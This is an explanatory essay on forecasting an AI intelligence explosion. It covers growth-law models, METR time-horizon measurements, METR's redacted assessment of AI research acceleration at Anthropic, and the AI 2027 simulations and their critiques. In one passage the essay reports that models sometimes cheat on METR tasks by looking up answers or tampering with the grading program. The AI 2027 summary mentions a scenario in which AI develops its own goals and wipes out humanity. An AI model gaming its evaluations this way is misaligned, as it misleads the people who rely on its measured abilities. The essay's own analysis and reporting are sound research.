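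The narrow ranges in the top rows also rely on the waits being independent. A chip shortage or a new regulation could delay hundreds of small improvements at once, and such delays would add up instead of cancelling. So even if AI progress consists of small steps, a range of 15.5 to 17.9 months is probably too narrow.

In this model, luck changes only the date of an explosion. As in the smooth law, an explosion is certain if r is above 1 and impossible otherwise.

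### Not knowing r

The ranges so far assume that r is known to be about 1.39. The estimates of r from past research are far less certain, and one has a 90% interval from 0.727 to 2.094. Li and colleagues turn this interval into a log-normal prior. A prior is a distribution for what someone believes about a number before seeing more evidence, and log-normal means that the logarithm of r follows a bell curve. Under this prior, r has a 74% chance of being above 1. If it is, the median time to the explosion is 17.3 months, with a 15% chance of more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten.

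These times apply only if there is an explosion. Multiplying their probabilities by 0.743, the probability that r is above 1, gives the overall probabilities.

| Time after AI takes over all the research | If r is above 1 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion within 17.3 months | 50% | 37% |
| Explosion within 5 years | 85% | 63% |
| Explosion within 10 years | 93% | 69% |
| Explosion after more than 10 years | 7% | 5% |
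| No explosion | 0% | 26% |

Quoting only the median of 17.3 months would suggest an even chance of an explosion by then, but the overall chance is little more than one in three. The same prior puts the overall median at about 27 months. The overall chance rises by only six percentage points between year five and year ten, so if five years had passed without an explosion, the most likely explanation would be that r was never above 1.

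The table leaves out luck because Li and colleagues use the smooth law for this calculation. Luck would widen the range much less than uncertainty about r does. If r is known and each improvement is the size of a doubling, the 5% and 95% points are 9.7 and 31.9 months. With r drawn from the prior and no luck, they are about 5 months and nearly 15 years, even after excluding every case in which r is 1 or lower.

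The prior is open to doubt because it comes from a single subfield of AI research. Ho and Whitfill's estimates for two other subfields have different intervals, and log-normal curves fitted to those intervals in the same way would give chances of roughly 53% and 97% that r is above 1. Li and colleagues wanted to show what follows from being unsure about r near the threshold, and they don't claim that their prior is right.

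The average waiting time is therefore infinite, even among the cases in which an explosion is certain. The waiting time is proportional to 1/ε, so it is enormous when r is barely above 1 and ε is close to zero. Such values of r are unlikely, but not unlikely enough to keep the average finite. For long waits, the chance of exceeding t months is about 8.67/t, which is about 7% for ten years, 3.6% for twenty and 1.8% for forty. Because this chance only halves each time the wait doubles, the cases between ten and twenty years add about six months to the average, those between twenty and forty years add another six, and so on without end.

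A forecaster who simulated this model would not notice the problem at once, because any finite number of runs has a finite average, which might look reasonable. But that average would depend on how many runs landed close to r = 1 and on when the forecaster cut off runs that took centuries. The median hardly depends on these extreme cases. Forecasters should therefore report medians rather than averages, together with the chance that the event takes more than five or ten years and the chance that it never happens.

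### Forecasting from inside the explosion

Li and colleagues prove that in one respect the forecast doesn't improve as the explosion approaches. If the forecaster knows r and all the other numbers in the model, the time remaining, measured in current doubling times, always has the same distribution. With doubling-sized improvements, its mean is 4.22 doubling times and its 5% and 95% points are 2.148 and 7.098.

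With the initial expected doubling time of 4.5 months, this gives a range of 9.7 to 31.9 months. Once the doubling time has fallen to one month, the range is 2.1 to 7.1 months. The range now spans a few months instead of a couple of years, but its upper end is still 3.3 times its lower end. The remaining waits follow the same pattern as the earlier ones on a shorter scale, so chance affects them just as much in proportion.

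The forecast date also moves a day later each day that researchers wait for an improvement, because the expected time remaining stays the same. When the improvement arrives, the date jumps earlier. Someone following the forecasts might accuse the forecaster of postponing the explosion and then panicking, although each update was correct.

Suppose a government needs twelve months to put safeguards in place and wants a 95% chance of finishing before the explosion. It has to start while 2.148 times the expected doubling time is at least twelve months, so the doubling time must be at least 5.6 months. In Chan and colleagues' example, the doubling time is already down to 4.5 months when AI takes over all the research. A government that waited until then would have a 14% chance of being too late. If it planned around the mean of 19 months, it would think it had seven months to spare.

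Real forecasters don't know r, but they could learn something about it by watching the first few doublings. Their relative uncertainty could then shrink for a while, though not below the part that comes from luck.

### How late acceleration becomes visible

The government in this example also has to notice that an explosion is under way. Li and colleagues examine how soon it could do so, using a test that favours the observer in almost every respect. The observer sees every improvement, knows exactly when it arrived, and knows the initial pace. The observer only has to tell whether improvements keep arriving at a constant average rate or each one speeds up the next by a known amount. The observer must decide after a fixed number of improvements, with at most a 5% chance of error whichever is true.

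| Each improvement makes the software | Improvements needed | Average time until the decision | Average time left before the explosion | 5% and 95% points of the time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% better | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months | 9.4 and 10.8 months |
| 10% better | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months | 4.4 and 6.9 months |
| Twice as good | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months | 0.9 and 2.8 months |
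| Ten times as good | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months | 0.1 and 0.6 months |

If each improvement is a doubling, the observer becomes sure only after nine of them. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and the explosion is on average less than two months away. Each doubling raises the pace by just 31%, but the waits between doublings vary much more than that by chance, so two or three short waits in a row are weak evidence of acceleration.

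Small improvements give earlier warning. The observer needs more of them, but they arrive much more often. If each improvement raises the pace by an eighth as much, the observer needs only about four times as many, because the speed-up accumulates and is easier to see in each later wait. At 1% per improvement, the observer can decide after about six and a half months and still has ten months left.

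The amount of warning thus depends on whether AI progress comes in small steps or large leaps, which nobody has measured. The test is too optimistic in other respects. An observer who didn't know the initial pace would probably need about 1.6 times as many improvements, although Li and colleagues haven't proved this figure. If the amount of acceleration could be anything above zero, no fixed number of improvements would be enough, because a slight acceleration looks almost the same as none.

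It is also unclear what the observer would count. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by one of its models, and a day later it withdrew three because of a sign error. The company had grouped the 722 into 372 families of related results. An observer counting new ideas could defend several totals, and none of them would measure how much the ideas had improved AI.

However, the test uses only the timing of improvements. An auditor inside an AI company could also see how much of the research AI was doing and how long each development cycle took, which both Ord and Chan and colleagues want companies to report. This evidence might reveal an explosion well before the timing did. World population gives some reason to look beyond the headline figure, since its growth rate began to fall three decades before the total dropped below the curve.

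### What a deployment delay does to the date

Suppose every improvement has to wait three months before the AI researchers can use it, for example because training takes that long. Li and colleagues found that a constant delay like this keeps software quality finite. This holds however large r is, and for both the random and smooth versions of the growth law.

The proof divides time into three-month periods. In the first period, AI that already existed at the start does all the research. Its abilities are finite, so it can make only finite progress. In the next period, the researchers are at best as good as the software that existed when that period began, and the quality of that software is also finite. The same holds for every later period, so the quality of the software is finite on every date. In the random version too, only finitely many improvements can arrive before any given date.

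Growth would still be very fast. With r at 1.39 and a delay of three months, the *logarithm* of software quality eventually doubles about every 6.4 months in the smooth version of the model. Software that was a thousand times as good as at the start would be about a million times as good six months later, and about a trillion times as good six months after that. Since quality never becomes infinite, a forecaster would have to choose a different event to date, such as when progress becomes ten times as fast as before automation.

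The proof assumes that every improvement goes through the delay, so it would not apply if AI could also improve its own tools instantly. For the random version, Li and colleagues prove only that there is no explosion in finite time, and they leave its long-run growth rate as an open problem.

A company's decisions can also change the form of the growth. If it permanently assigned half of its automated workforce to tasks other than improving AI, such as safety research, the explosion in the smooth law would take about 2.6 times as long to arrive. If that share instead rose with the quality of the software, from 47% at ten times the initial quality to 85% at a thousand times, growth would stay exponential and there would be no singularity. Forecasting the date therefore depends partly on predicting what companies will choose to do, which data on past research productivity cannot settle.

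### Three layers of uncertainty

A forecast of the explosion can be wrong because of chance, its parameters or the form of its model. Chance remains a source of error even when the forecaster knows the right equation and the value of every parameter. Better data can reduce uncertainty about the parameters, but that doesn't help if the equation leaves out something decisive, such as falling birth rates or a three-month training run.

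The ranges in this section each cover only part of the uncertainty. Von Foerster's 5.5 years covered uncertainty in the parameters of one curve. Li and colleagues' range of 9.7 to 31.9 months covers only chance, and their calculation with an uncertain r covers only that parameter. Forecasters who simulate AI progress usually draw many parameters at random, and some add random delays, but all runs of a simulation use the same equations. A typical error bar therefore omits model uncertainty, even though the population forecast failed because its model was wrong.

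A forecaster can account for the chance that the model is wrong by giving it a probability. Suppose someone accepts the 63% chance of an explosion within five years of full automation if the growth law has the right form, thinks there is a 70% chance that it does, and expects no explosion otherwise. The overall chance of an explosion is then 44% within five years and 48% within ten, and it never gets much above 52%. The overall median moves from about two years to about nineteen. If the person were only 65% sure of the growth law, there would be no overall median, because the chance of an explosion would never reach 50%.

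## Extrapolating measured AI progress

The growth law describes what happens after AI takes over all the research at a company, but not when the takeover will happen. To estimate the date, forecasters measure what AI can do now and extend the trend. They rely most on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

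### How METR measures a time horizon

Most AI tests are poor for tracking trends because models soon get nearly everything right, and scores on a harder replacement can't be compared with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR got round this. METR combined three collections of tasks, ranging from easy to hard, and measured difficulty by the time a skilled person needs. One collection had 66 single-step tasks that take a software developer 1 to 30 seconds, while another had research problems on which most experts make some progress in eight hours.

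Each model attempts the tasks, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. For a task that takes a person time t, the curve can be written as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The exponent b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of 16 hours succeeds about half the time on test tasks that would take a person 16 hours, though the model itself may finish much sooner.

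The original study used 170 tasks and 13 models from 2019 to 2025, according to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025). GPT-2, one of the early models, failed every task that took people more than a minute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest, had a horizon of 59 minutes. Over the whole period, the horizon doubled about every seven months.

METR estimates an interval for each horizon by repeatedly resampling its tasks and the models' attempts and refitting the curve. The intervals have widened as models have improved. For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that METR needs some tasks a model can solve and some it can't, and Opus 4.6 solved several of the hardest. That left few tasks to show where its ability ended. Its successor, Claude Mythos Preview, has a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and an interval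 of 8.5 to 55 hours.

The human times are uncertain too. People had at most eight hours for a task, and METR counted only the times of those who succeeded, as the blog emptysqua.re points out. Nobody could finish a 16-hour task under that limit, so its length has to be estimated. Leaving out people who ran out of time also makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, which lowers the measured horizon. Resampling the tasks doesn't correct errors in their lengths.

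Models also sometimes cheat, for example by looking up the answer or tampering with the program that marks their work. The horizon is lower if these attempts count as failures than if they count as successes. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, while the two ends of Mythos Preview's interval differ by a factor of six and a half.

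### From 16 hours to a working year

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when AI will be able to complete a 2,000-hour task, about one person's working year. That is 125 times 16 hours, or about seven doublings. In January 2026 METR gave three doubling times: 89 days for models since 2024, 131 days for models since 2023, and 196 days for the whole series since 2019. The table shows how long it would take to reach 2,000 hours at each rate, counting from spring 2026, when METR measured Mythos Preview.

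| Horizon in spring 2026 | Doubling every 89 days | Every 131 days | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 1.9 years | 2.8 years | 4.2 years |
| 16 hours | 1.7 years | 2.5 years | 3.7 years |
| 55 hours | 1.3 years | 1.9 years | 2.8 years |

With a 131-day doubling time, going from one end of METR's interval to the other shifts the forecast date by just under a year. At the middle doubling time, the difference between a true horizon of 12 hours and one of 16 hours shifts it by less than two months. With a 16-hour horizon, going from the fastest trend to the slowest shifts it by two years, from late 2027 to around the end of 2029. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox accordingly advises policymakers to watch the slope of the curve more than the latest point on it.

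The slope depends on which models the forecaster includes, and it may change. *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay, estimated from recent models that horizons double about every 3.5 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. It also plotted a scenario in which growth slows to the old seven-month doubling by the end of 2026. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that many people instead expect horizons to grow faster than exponentially at some point, because an AI that can plan and correct its errors over several weeks should be able to do so over several months.

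METR's early forecast shows how much a change of slope can matter. In 2025 METR calculated that AI would reach a horizon of 167 hours, a month of work, between late 2028 and early 2031. Even an extrapolation from the bottom of Mythos Preview's interval, using the slowest doubling time, now has AI reaching that horizon by about mid-2028. The whole 2025 range already looks too late, and measuring the 2025 models precisely would not have prevented this.

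The horizon also depends on the required success rate. According to the futurist Ramez Naam, Mythos Preview's horizon at 80% success is about 4 hours. A fourfold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons means that b is 1. The same curve gives a 99% horizon of about ten minutes, although a value so far from the 50% point depends heavily on the curve having the right shape.

| Success rate | Horizon in spring 2026 | Time to 2,000 hours, doubling every 89 days | Every 131 days | Every 196 days |
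|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 1.7 years | 2.5 years | 3.7 years |
| 80% | 4 hours | 2.2 years | 3.2 years | 4.8 years |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 3.3 years | 4.9 years | 7.3 years |

Requiring 80% success adds two doublings, slightly more than the distance from 16 hours to either end of the interval but less than the interval's full width. Requiring 99% adds more than six, far more than the full width. The appropriate success rate depends on how easily a company can check the work. A coder that fails half the time is useful if automatic tests catch the failures, but a year-long project with a hidden mistake could be worse than no project.

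Horizons at different success rates can grow at different speeds, so measured progress depends on which success rate is used. Claude Opus 4.5 set a record with a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

### What METR found at Anthropic

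All these extrapolations assume a constant doubling time. If AI is already speeding up AI research, the doubling time should be getting shorter, and this might show inside an AI company before it shows in public. METR looked for evidence of this at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though it could use Anthropic's models for free.

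Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on computing, staffing, code output and the use of AI agents, but in a few cases withheld information it considered too sensitive. The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale. The 1.9-fold acceleration (interval 1.5 to 2.8), which METR dates from October 2025, comes from this measurement.

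That interval applies to one way of analysing the scores. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case the 1.4 would be less informative about Anthropic.

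Three of the unreleased models finished training between July and October 2026. The newest internal models make it harder to argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend. The blogger thezvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one could still argue this from the public models alone. The internal models also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

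METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) rules out faster growth in training computing as the cause of the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. On that guess, if progress was then twice as fast as before, it would have been about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025, so AI may not explain 80% of the extra progress over the whole year.

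Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly helped human researchers and made few important contributions alone. METR saw no bottleneck in computing, data or ideas that would stop further progress within twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation as it learned more. It also warned that the benchmarks favour tasks whose answers are easy to check, so progress on vaguer work could be slower. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen again recently, and the index had at times understated gains in real use.

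### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than the benchmarks do. The Indian Express reports that those using the company's most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had said a few months earlier about Mythos 5. METR drew this figure partly from informal polls on Anthropic's messaging system. When Anthropic earlier reported a fourfold gain, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked for basic details such as the question's wording and how long people spent answering it.

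People outside Anthropic report smaller gains. In a survey by METR (2026), the median estimates were that AI made participants' work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and 3 times as fast. METR had tentative reasons to think that even these estimates were too high. Value can increase less than speed because some of the tasks people do faster with AI would not have been worth doing at the old speed.

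Code output is a less subjective measure. In the second quarter of 2026, each engineer at Anthropic contributed eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because more code isn't necessarily better code. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, nevertheless calculated that, under standard economic assumptions, the increase implies coding agents more than doubled researchers' effective output. He assumed that code quality had not fallen, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

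A large productivity gain would be mixed evidence for an explosion. In the growth law, the pace of progress depends on research effort raised to the power λ. If effort rose 12-fold and the pace of progress only doubled, λ would be about 0.28. With Chan and colleagues' β of 1.01, r would then be far below 1, and full automation would not cause an explosion. If effort also doubled, λ would be 1. To match their λ of 1.40 with the same doubling of pace, effort would need to have risen by only about 64%.

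This calculation is too simple to estimate r. The 12-fold figure comes from users of the newest model, while the doubling of progress covers a longer period in which ideas may have become harder to find. But the calculation shows that we can't simply add the employees' reports to the benchmark trend as two reasons to expect an explosion.

Anthropic also rates how much of its AI research Claude leads under human supervision. By its ratings, the share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Todd extended this trend and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The trend covers only six months, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

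### The evidence Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that they relied on the missing material. METR acknowledged that this left the public too dependent on its judgement, especially since much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

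*Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but he thought publishing the causes of the acceleration would have revealed commercial secrets and shown other companies how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

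Reporting only that an estimate falls below a threshold can hide its uncertainty, as an earlier disagreement between Anthropic and METR shows. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, it considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded 2, although it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. With an uncertainty of several tenths in either direction, an estimate of 1.97 gives hardly any reason to believe that the true value is below 2.

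The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to such thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### A steadier index

Epoch's public index shows no comparable acceleration over the past year. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in April 2026 by fitting several kinds of curve to four measures of progress and testing how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the measures had sped up since 2023: the index, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, and a set of mathematics benchmarks. A pair of straight lines with different slopes predicted these three better than the other curves did, including one that keeps getting steeper.

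In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dates the change in the index to April 2024, when the best score began to rise about 90% faster. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. The rate has barely changed since then. The top score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, compared with a rate of about 15 points a year following the 2024 change.

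A single change of slope looks more like the effect of one important invention than of a feedback loop. But the index would also rise steadily if AI's help only offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. And acceleration may be hard to see this early. In Li and colleagues' test, an observer with perfect data needed nine doublings to be sure of it.

The public index and METR's finding could both be accurate, partly because the public index leaves out unreleased models. Todd suggests that Anthropic's version probably also contains more coding and agent tasks, while progress at the top of Epoch's depends more on mathematics, but he could not get a clear explanation of the difference. He gives Anthropic's version more weight because a feedback loop would need coding agents.

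Another possibility is that Anthropic was catching up with its competitors. A company that starts behind can improve twice as fast for a year without the best model in the industry improving any faster. METR listed an unusually slow start from 2023 to 2025 as a reason it might have overestimated the acceleration.

The choice between the two indices makes a large difference to a forecast. Naam describes a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, so at 15 points a year the horizon doubles three times a year. If the 50% horizon grows at the same rate, it goes from 16 to 2,000 hours in about 2.3 years. At twice that pace, it takes 14 months. With METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 times the original pace, it could take 9 to 21 months.

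### Short tasks inside OpenAI and Google

Time horizons and capability indices both depend on tasks whose answers a computer can mark. OpenAI and Google have also published how often their AI succeeds at work from inside the companies. In September 2026 OpenAI released monthly data for January to July, broken down by task length. Google published a similar chart for a single period, and OpenAI extended its series in November.

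In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faults in the AI's tools. Benchmark trends imply 80% horizons 41 times as long as Google's and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. The original *AI 2027* scenario implied a horizon more than 100 times as long.

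Some of the gap comes from how people measure task length. METR times skilled people who are new to the problem, and a specialist who knows the code might finish up to ten times as fast. If the companies' figures are in specialists' time, the gap with OpenAI could shrink from 33-fold to about 3-fold, which is less than two doublings. Naam knows about this difference and considers the remaining gap serious. He also credits the *AI 2027* team with expecting a gap.

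A constant 33-fold gap would only delay a forecast, by about five doublings, or 1.8 years at a doubling time of 131 days, so Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing. In his September essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he interpreted OpenAI's first data as showing no improvement on real research tasks. The newer data show some improvement between June and October, but in his analysis the horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend or the *AI 2027* scenario would predict.

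The success rate could have stayed flat even if the AI improved. METR gives every model the same tasks, but researchers choose what to give their AI, and they are likely to try harder tasks as it improves. A 15-minute task in October may therefore be more difficult than a 15-minute task in June. OpenAI could test this by giving old and new models the same sample of real tasks.

AI can also speed up research a lot even if its success rate is low. According to METR, people at Anthropic still direct the work and AI assists them, so a researcher can discard a failed attempt and keep a good one. An AI that often fails at a 30-minute task can still save a lot of time if a person needs only two minutes to notice each failure. Naam's figures are stronger evidence against AI soon doing research without people than against a large speedup, and the growth law's explosion begins only when AI does research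 without people.

Naam points out that the rising research spending Garicano and Imas found could also explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis doesn't establish how much of the gain came from AI. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out the spending explanation, because a company can also spend more on staff, experiments and running AI agents.

Extrapolating from the real-task data would give much later dates. Going from 16 minutes to 2,000 hours takes almost 13 doublings. Starting in October 2026, that would take until mid-2031 with a doubling time of 131 days, or late 2033 with one of 196 days. If a specialist's hour is worth several of METR's, 2,000 specialist hours would also be a much larger project than 2,000 of METR's. But Naam's figures come from OpenAI and Google, while METR measured the acceleration at Anthropic. Naam calls Anthropic's secrecy irresponsible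 and points out that it has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's. Without such data, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's models do better on real research or only on benchmarks.

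## Simulated timelines: AI 2027 and its revisions

The date found by extending the trend in time horizons depends on the chosen doubling time and required horizon. A simulated timeline is produced by sampling these values at random thousands of times and collecting the resulting dates. The AI Futures Project published the best-known forecast of this kind in April 2025, alongside its scenario *AI 2027*. It has since published four major revisions, one moving the forecast later and three moving it earlier, so each new forecast can be compared with the group's previous range.

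### From inputs to percentiles

The group's first model forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, a slightly more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. A superhuman coder is an AI as productive as a company's whole coding staff would be if every programmer were as good as the best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies. The simpler version of the model starts with the 80% time horizon and projects how long it will take to double its way to the length such a coder would need.

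| Input | Value in April 2025 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Current 80% horizon | 15 minutes in every run | METR's measurement |
| First doubling time | 4.5 months (80% range: 2.5 to 9) | METR's trend, plus judgement about which period to use |
| Shape of the trend | Constant doubling time, or each doubling 10% shorter than the last | Judgement |
| Required horizon | 1.5 months of human work (Nikola Jurkovic) or 10 years (Eli Lifland) | Judgement |
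| Speed-up of research by AI | About 1.1-fold at first, then rising | Mostly judgement |

In each run of a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a value for every uncertain input, projects the horizon forward and records the date when the horizon reaches the requirement. The computer then sorts the runs by date, placing those that never reach the requirement last. With 10,000 runs, the 1,000th gives the 10th percentile, the 5,000th the median and the 9,000th the 90th percentile.

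Adding more runs makes the percentiles more exact but no more accurate. If the forecasters have guessed the required horizon badly, ten million runs will all contain the same bad guess. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which introduced a later version, says that only some of the values come from data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Each forecaster then uses judgement again to adjust the output for whatever the model leaves out.

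### The scenario and its authors' medians

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, led the work on *AI 2027*. Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record in competitions, did much of the modelling, and the blogger Scott Alexander helped write it. In the story, coding agents greatly speed up AI research in 2027, AI passes human level in the middle of that year, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. In one of the two endings, AI wipes out humanity.

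Kokotajlo's and Lifland's own medians were later than the story's dates. For AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks (TED-AI), Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. For the superhuman coder, the two versions of the model gave 2027 and 2028, but Lifland said 2030 because he suspected the model was missing something. Alexander therefore described the story in *Introducing AI 2027* as an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

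A detailed story can describe events happening faster than its writer expects. Suppose a forecast has four independent stages, each with a 50% chance of taking 3 months, a 30% chance of taking 9 months and a 20% chance of taking 24 months. If the writer picks the most likely length for each stage, the story will span 12 months. But the chance that all four stages go that fast is only 6%, and the median total is 33 months.

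The plot's details are even less certain than its dates. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland recalled that the team had given perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the goals the story's AIs develop. Any other specific set of goals would have been unlikely too.

Many readers nevertheless took 2027 as the forecast. In January 2026 The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the AI Futures Project had delayed its timeline by about three years and now predicted superintelligence in 2034. The group objected that such articles had compared Kokotajlo's old most likely year with the output of a new model using Lifland's inputs. That output came from a single run with every input at its median value, so it could differ considerably from Lifland's median, which is taken over thousands of runs. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median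 for TED-AI moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035.

### A curve with a built-in deadline

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the model. His main target was the faster-than-exponential trend, which the forecasters gave a probability of 40 to 45%. In this version, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite within four years.

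The starting horizon therefore hardly matters. The table shows how long it takes to reach Lifland's requirement of ten working years, not counting any speed-up of research by AI.

| Starting horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 15 nanoseconds | 19.5 years | 3.7 years |

An AI that could do only 15 nanoseconds of human work would be useless, but on the accelerating curve it would be less than eight months behind one that could do 15 minutes. A Reddit user ran the full simulation starting from 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date was still the middle of 2026. The median moved to 2035, presumably because many of the runs used a constant doubling time.

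The accelerating curve also makes the forecast less sensitive to disagreement about the required horizon. Lifland's requirement of ten years is 80 times Jurkovic's of 1.5 months. With a constant doubling time, this difference shifts the date by 28 months, but with the accelerating curve it shifts it by only eight. The assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last matters much more, and the original model gave that figure no uncertainty. An AI starting from a 15-minute horizon would take 4.2 years to reach Lifland's requirement if the figure were 5%, and 2.3 years if it were 15%.

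The data could not settle which curve was right. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's measurements about equally well, but by 2030 one had an infinite horizon and the other had reached only a few months. Waiting a year would not have helped much, because the two versions that differ by three years in the first row of the table would still have been almost indistinguishable. Starting from 15 minutes, the constant trend gives a horizon of about 95 minutes after twelve months and the accelerating one about 115. By spring 2026 the measured 80% horizon was about 4 hours, longer than either curve implies. This suggests that the initial doubling time was too long, but it is little evidence about the shape of the curve.

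AI 2027 gave several reasons to expect acceleration. One was that extending a person's range from one-month projects to two-month projects takes few extra skills, while extending it from one day to two is harder. Another was that METR's trend had recently sped up. titotal replied that AI has far more examples of short tasks to learn from, and that the recent speed-up could be a one-off gain from a new training method.

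He also applied the model's formula for research speed to past years. It implied that AI research was about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, but Jurkovic's own estimate of AI's contribution was 3 to 30%. The description of the more complicated version of the model included a curve fitted to scores on a set of research tasks, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves, and the curve was only one influence on their choice. A chart that the team had promoted as its prediction did not come from the model.

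Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted several of these points and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They agreed that the chart was unrepresentative and dropped one of their arguments for acceleration. Lifland had meanwhile released an updated model in which the 10% figure was uncertain and acceleration could begin later. It gave medians of 2029 and 2030 for the superhuman coder, with a 25 to 40% chance by the end of 2027. Even without built-in acceleration, the authors put that chance above 10%.

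The AI 2027 forecasters argued that a forecast should include important factors even if nobody has measured them. They called their model the "least bad" one available and asked what people should use instead. titotal recommended plans that work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland partly agreed, but thought it hard to choose such plans without at least a rough idea of how likely the early and late dates are.

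titotal's critique shows that the model was poor *independent* evidence for a near date, because much of the result came directly from a belief about the shape of the curve. It doesn't show that a near date was unlikely. The team went on correcting the model, and in July 2025 Lifland moved his TED-AI median from 2031 to 2033, partly because of those corrections.

### December 2025: five years later

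The rebuilt model of December 2025 predicts full coding automation three to five years later than the previous version did. It divides progress into three stages. AI first learns to do all the coding, then acquires "research taste" (the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them), and finally improves itself without human researchers.

The AI Futures Project compared the old and new models using Lifland's median inputs. The date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031, for these reasons:

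| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates of inputs, mostly about the horizon trend | 1 year |
| Less help from AI before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing and staff | 1 year |
| Computing for experiments counted as an input | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 of these five years came from horizons growing more slowly than the team had expected. Most of the rest came from changes to the model's structure. The old version assumed that if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software would permanently improve twice as fast. This amounts to setting β to zero in the growth law, so that ideas never get harder to find. The team had not realised it was assuming this. A programming error had also exaggerated how much AI would help before it could do all the coding.

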